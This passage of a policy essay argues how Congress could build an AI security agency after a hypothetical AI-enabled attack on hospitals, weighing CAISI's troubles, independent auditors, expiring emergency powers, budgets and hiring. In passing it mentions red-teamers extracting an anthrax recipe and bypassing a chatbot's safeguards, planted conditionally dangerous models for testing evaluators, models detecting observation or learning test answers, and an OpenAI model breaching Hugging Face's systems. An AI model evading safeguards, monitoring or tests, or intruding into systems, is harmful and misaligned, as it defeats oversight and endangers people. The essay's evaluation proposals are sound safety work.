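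But Commerce exists largely to promote American business, much as the FAA once had to promote aviation. CAISI is also in poor shape. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

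It is also unclear who runs the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the center. According to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, some people argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, which could happen even if the center also gained those benefits.

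If the inquiry found that the attackers had used AI to design a weapon, the Energy Department would be a better host, because it runs secure laboratories and can handle classified tests. Moving the work there would delay it, since the evaluators would have to start again under new rules.

Early warning signs that Congress had picked the wrong host would be that the department asks to be excused, the evaluators have two bosses, or their reports stop appearing. CAISI's evaluators already have two bosses, and their reports have stopped appearing. Congress could fix both problems by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and a legal duty to publish.

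### Deciding who does the testing

Private and federal screeners did about equally well when they had the same pay, training and rules. This suggests that whether AI evaluators work for the government or a private firm matters less than who picks them, who pays for their work and who sets the test. Before 2001 the airlines picked and paid the screening firms, which competed on price.

AI companies are in much the same position today. Safety claims about their models rest on their own evaluations or those of vendors they chose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The Federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits with standards set by the government.

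An AI security agency could combine government and private testing. A core group of officials would design the tests and run the most sensitive ones, while accredited outside firms ran the rest. The agency would assign firms to developers and pay them from a fee charged to all developers, so no firm would depend on pleasing the developer it was testing.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to talk to staff, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also thinks auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. The agency could rotate its teams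 every few months, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Using contractors lets an agency move quickly. Within 11 weeks the British taskforce had agreed to work with several outside groups, including the evaluation nonprofit ARC Evals and the security firm Trail of Bits. A new agency could do the same if it first hired enough people who know how to supervise contracts, which the TSA failed to do.

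If no audit delays or changes a release in the first year, the auditors are probably too close to the companies. It would be just as worrying if the agency's own staff couldn't repeat an auditor's result.

### Writing emergency powers that expire

The agency would first need a legal right to examine models, including those a company uses only internally. Without that right, it couldn't know when to use its other powers. The British institute depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law,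 including the lack of a right to test models and of a power to halt them.

The agency head should be able to halt a model on the day of the attack, but should have to produce written evidence to keep it halted. The FRONTIER Act, with its orders of 45 and 90 days and its route to a federal court, is a better template for this power than the TSA's open-ended emergency rules.

A danger may outlast a 45-day order, and a company could stall until the order expires. Allowing renewal on new findings addresses both problems. Courts may also struggle with secret technical evidence, so Congress could give the judges their own technical adviser with a security clearance.

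Some of the decisions could also be made in advance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, recommends agreeing on "red lines" before a crisis. Crossing one would set off a protocol that everyone already knew. The paper's example is a duty to report threats involving AI-designed biological weapons. For the American agency, a red line might be a model that can carry out a complete attack on a hospital network without human help. Fixed triggers would leave officials less room to favor or punish a company, but they might not cover an unforeseen danger, so the agency would also need some general emergency power.

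Repeated renewals based on the same evidence would show that the agency's power to issue orders had too few limits. Requiring the agency to ask the White House before each order would restrict that power too much or make it too political.

### Setting deadlines, and the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act

Congress gave the TSA deadlines for hiring staff and installing machines but none for improving detection. Deadlines for an AI security agency should require test results, and the early ones should cover only what the agency controls.

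The SAFE AI Act would let the secretary of commerce issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of its other provisions would wait 18 months. The British institute's history suggests that 18 months is too long to wait for testing but perhaps about right for binding standards. The AI Safety Institute, as it was called until 2025, had begun testing models before their release by the time it was almost eight months old. By April 2026 it could publish findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), though reaching that speed had taken nearly three years.

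The delay also means that for a year and a half, the secretary could block a model but would not have the evaluators the bill provides for, and would have to rely on CAISI's small staff or the company's own account. Standards written in the first few months might also describe models that companies had replaced by the time the standards took effect.

A staggered timetable would fit the evidence better than one date for everything:

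| Time after the law passes | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Developers report serious incidents and give evaluators access to their models |
| 90 days | CAISI's staff and outside partners run a first, simple round of tests on each leading model |
| Nine months | The agency tests new models before release and sends Congress the results |
| 18 months | Binding standards take effect, and the agency revises them every year |

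These dates are estimates, and the nine-month figure is based on Britain's experience. The first two rows use the method that kept checkpoints open in 2002, when the government took over the existing screening companies while it recruited its own staff.

Companies would have good reasons to want the full 18 months. They need time to learn the rules and adapt, and rushed standards can be bad. But these reasons apply much less to reporting an incident or letting an evaluator in.

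It would also be safer to require a test whenever a model reaches a set level of ability, with fixed dates only as a minimum. A draft House bill would have required audits of four leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under that schedule, a company could train and start using a model between two audits.

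Congress should worry if the agency's first reports count staff, meetings and signed agreements, but contain no test results.

### How many evaluators the money would buy

The House bill to put CAISI into law would authorize $20 million a year, though its sponsor wanted $100 million. British figures give a rough idea of what either sum would buy.

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job notice, lists pay of £105,000 to £115,000 for middle-grade technical staff. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of their £61,620 base salary, or about £17,850, into a pension. At a salary of £110,000, one evaluator costs £127,850 in pay and pension, or about $172,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

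Besides paying evaluators, an agency has to fund their computing power, managers, offices and security. According to ABC News, CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would therefore be about $80 million. The institute has about 200 employees, just over 100 of them technical, so it spends nearly $800,000 a year per technical employee.

An American agency might have to pay more than the British one does, so the last row of the table doubles pay and pensions and keeps all other costs the same. Headcounts are rounded down to whole numbers.

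| Assumption | Yearly cost per evaluator | Evaluators for $20 million | Evaluators for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and pension only | $172,000 | 116 | 581 |
| All costs, as in Britain | $800,000 | 25 | 125 |
| All costs, with doubled pay | $972,000 | 20 | 102 |

The second row is the most realistic, though it may be somewhat too pessimistic, because the British budget also pays for research grants that an American agency could do without. The first row shows how misleading it would be to divide a budget by a salary, since pay makes up only about a fifth of the full cost. Doubling pay would therefore reduce the number of evaluators the agency could fund by less than a fifth, which is worthwhile if higher pay attracts much better people.

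Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every kind of role on the development team, and 25 evaluators spread over six companies can't cover all those roles. But a small team can still find a lot. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The institute's testers also got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

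### Whether the agency could hire them in a year

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the British science department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had put his PhD on hold to join. The team then grew quickly:

| When | What the British team had |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher |
| September 2023 | A team with over 50 years of combined experience |
| October 2023 | Three times the research capacity, with 150 years of combined experience |
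| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |
| 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, about 200 employees in all |

The September and October figures come from progress reports by the Taskforce and by Hogarth (2023). Combined experience can make a team look stronger than it is, because one senior professor can add 20 years. The May 2024 figure, from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, is more useful because it is a headcount.

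At Britain's pace, an American agency could hire 25 evaluators in its first year but not 125. Hiring 30 at $800,000 each would cost $24 million, leaving $76 million of a $100 million budget. If the agency had to spend the rest by the end of the year, it would be tempted to sign large contracts in a hurry, as the TSA did in 2002. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency carry the money forward. The agency could also spend some of the surplus on computing power, since the British institute has found that the most informative tests may be expensive.

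The United States might hire faster than Britain did. It has more AI experts, CAISI already employs some, and an attack would make many people want to help. But the new agency would compete for the same few experts with the companies and the auditors they have promised to hire. Hogarth wrote in his second report that persuading leading researchers to join the government was the hardest part of his job, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Many of those who joined had turned down pay packages worth millions.

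Security checks would also slow hiring. Britain's AI Security Institute tells applicants that ordinary clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest level at least ten. An American agency with similar rules would lose many foreign researchers. It still shouldn't follow the TSA, which put thousands of screeners to work before it had finished checking them. It could let people work on published models while they wait for clearance, but it should keep them away from secret material until they have it.

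Congress let the TSA hire and fire screeners almost entirely as it liked. Britain gave its institute more freedom in stages. Companies can have a researcher at work within a week of applying, while civil servants normally have to go through an open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission let the institute skip that competition for a small number of specialist jobs, on condition that candidates passed technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments and allowed more exceptions as the institute's reporting improved. That seems a better model than the 2001 Act, because the agency can hire quickly while remaining under outside supervision.

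The agency would also need good administrators from the start. One of the taskforce's early hires was Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and was known for building teams. About half of the institute's employees today work in non-technical roles. The TSA, by contrast, began with borrowed managers who mostly didn't know federal purchasing rules.

Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid, since most qualified people have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after he joined, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. A new agency should require the same of its staff, and it would have to accept that some candidates will refuse.

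The plan has gone wrong if, after six months, the agency has many managers and vacancies but few people who can run a test, or if most of its evaluators are on loan from the companies they test.

### Measuring whether the agency works

Unlike the TSA, an AI security agency could start with a proper baseline. CAISI could run a fixed set of tests on the leading models now, and the agency could repeat them after the law takes effect.

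The agency would also have to test its own evaluators. At airports, testers hide a gun in a bag to see whether screeners find it. For AI, an outside group could train several models to behave dangerously under certain conditions and measure what share of them the agency's evaluators detect. The group should include some harmless models too, so that evaluators can't get a perfect score by flagging every model. GAO or another body outside the agency should keep the list of which models are dangerous.

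Fixed tests become less useful faster in AI than at airports. Once developers know the questions, a model may learn the answers without becoming safer. The agency would have to keep some tests secret and replace others. It should also record how much computing power it used each time, because using more from one year to the next could make models look more dangerous even if they were not.

Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's work when the model shows no sign of detecting that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warned that looking at random samples doesn't help anticipate new problems. The agency would probably need both sampling and designed tests, but neither is reliable yet.

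Someone also has to see the results. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the British institute's director to complain that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. This may only have been poor scheduling, and the institute isn't a regulator, but Congress shouldn't tolerate such delays from an agency that can shut down a company's main product. Scores that jump soon after developers learn about a test would also be suspicious.

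### Putting off a merger

After an attack, someone will propose combining CAISI with the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department's testing programs and perhaps parts of the intelligence agencies. The history of the Department of Homeland Security is a reason to wait, because its agencies had to reorganize just when the country feared another attack.

An AI merger would be far easier because it would combine a few hundred specialists rather than 170,000 employees. It would also put the people who find a dangerous model in the same agency as those who can stop it. Otherwise, the competing bills could leave testing in Commerce and the shutdown power in Homeland Security.

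Congress can get most of that benefit by giving one department both jobs in the first law and requiring the others to share what they know. It could then set a date, perhaps three years later, to decide whether to merge the rest. The case for a merger would be strong if two departments sent the same company contradictory orders before then. An immediate merger would be premature if it meant that evaluators spent their first months on office moves and email accounts.

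### Preparing before an attack

Several writers think most of this work should happen before a crisis. Chatham House concludes that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind" but have not reliably produced good governance, and that its quality depends heavily on earlier preparation. It says the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked partly because regulators and legal frameworks already existed, and that after the Chernobyl accident governments could negotiate through the existing International Atomic Energy Agency.

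gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, goes further and argues that existing proposals decide almost everything in a law passed after a crisis. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack of 2020.

The 2001 Act supports this only in part. Congress reused older text, but its most important choice, to make the screeners federal employees, went beyond what GAO had recommended. Preparing text in advance seems to settle the details people already agree on, but not the largest disputes, which remain open until the end.

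*You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* urges people in the field to write detailed plans for when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue. Its author heard that such planning had helped during a smaller crisis in July 2026, when an OpenAI model got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a humanitarian aid worker, recommends learning from disaster response, where agencies agree in advance on legal authority, warning systems and who does what.

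In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) want governments to start building an international AI agency now. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that institutions will succeed if they are designed before governments have a reason to join them. His example is the naval arms race after the First World War, which ended in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more warships.

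Leicht's argument is a good reason not to expect a law before an attack, but it doesn't count against preparing one. A tested draft bill, a set of baseline tests and a list of experts willing to serve would cost little and could save months. Congress could also give CAISI a permanent leader and a larger budget without creating a new agency.

### The case against a new agency

Some people would rather not have an AI security agency, even after an attack, partly because governments know too little to regulate well. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma, in which regulating too early may lock in bad policies and regulating too late may leave people exposed. They favor building on California's law, under which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. They expect stronger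 measures to follow, so their argument is mainly about the order of the steps.

Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* describes the related problem of writing rules for dangers that have barely appeared. After an attack, this would be a weaker objection to rules about the kind of harm the attack caused, but it would still be a strong objection to everything else legislators added to the bill that week.

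Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaces the states' separate rules. A new agency that just added another set of rules would not meet that condition. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, warns that a hasty government takeover of AI in the name of security could concentrate power permanently. The expiry dates and court review described above would reduce that risk, but a frightened Congress might leave them out.

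The government also has other tools. In June 2026 it stopped the use of two models with export controls, and courts can make companies pay for harm. Stan reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable precautions. A duty like that needs few officials and adapts as technology changes. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and export controls weren't designed for this.

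The most serious objection is that an American agency can't control every model that matters. The British committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models whose weights anyone can download, and that these are hard to control afterwards. Spending on defense would help against attackers whatever model they used. In October 2026 Britain announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, along with £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defense programs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

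The strength of this objection depends on the attack. If the hospital attackers had used a downloaded model, Congress would do better to spend most of the money on the hospitals' computer systems. In the case assumed here, the attackers got past the safeguards of a company's AI service, and an agency that had tested those safeguards might have found the weakness first.
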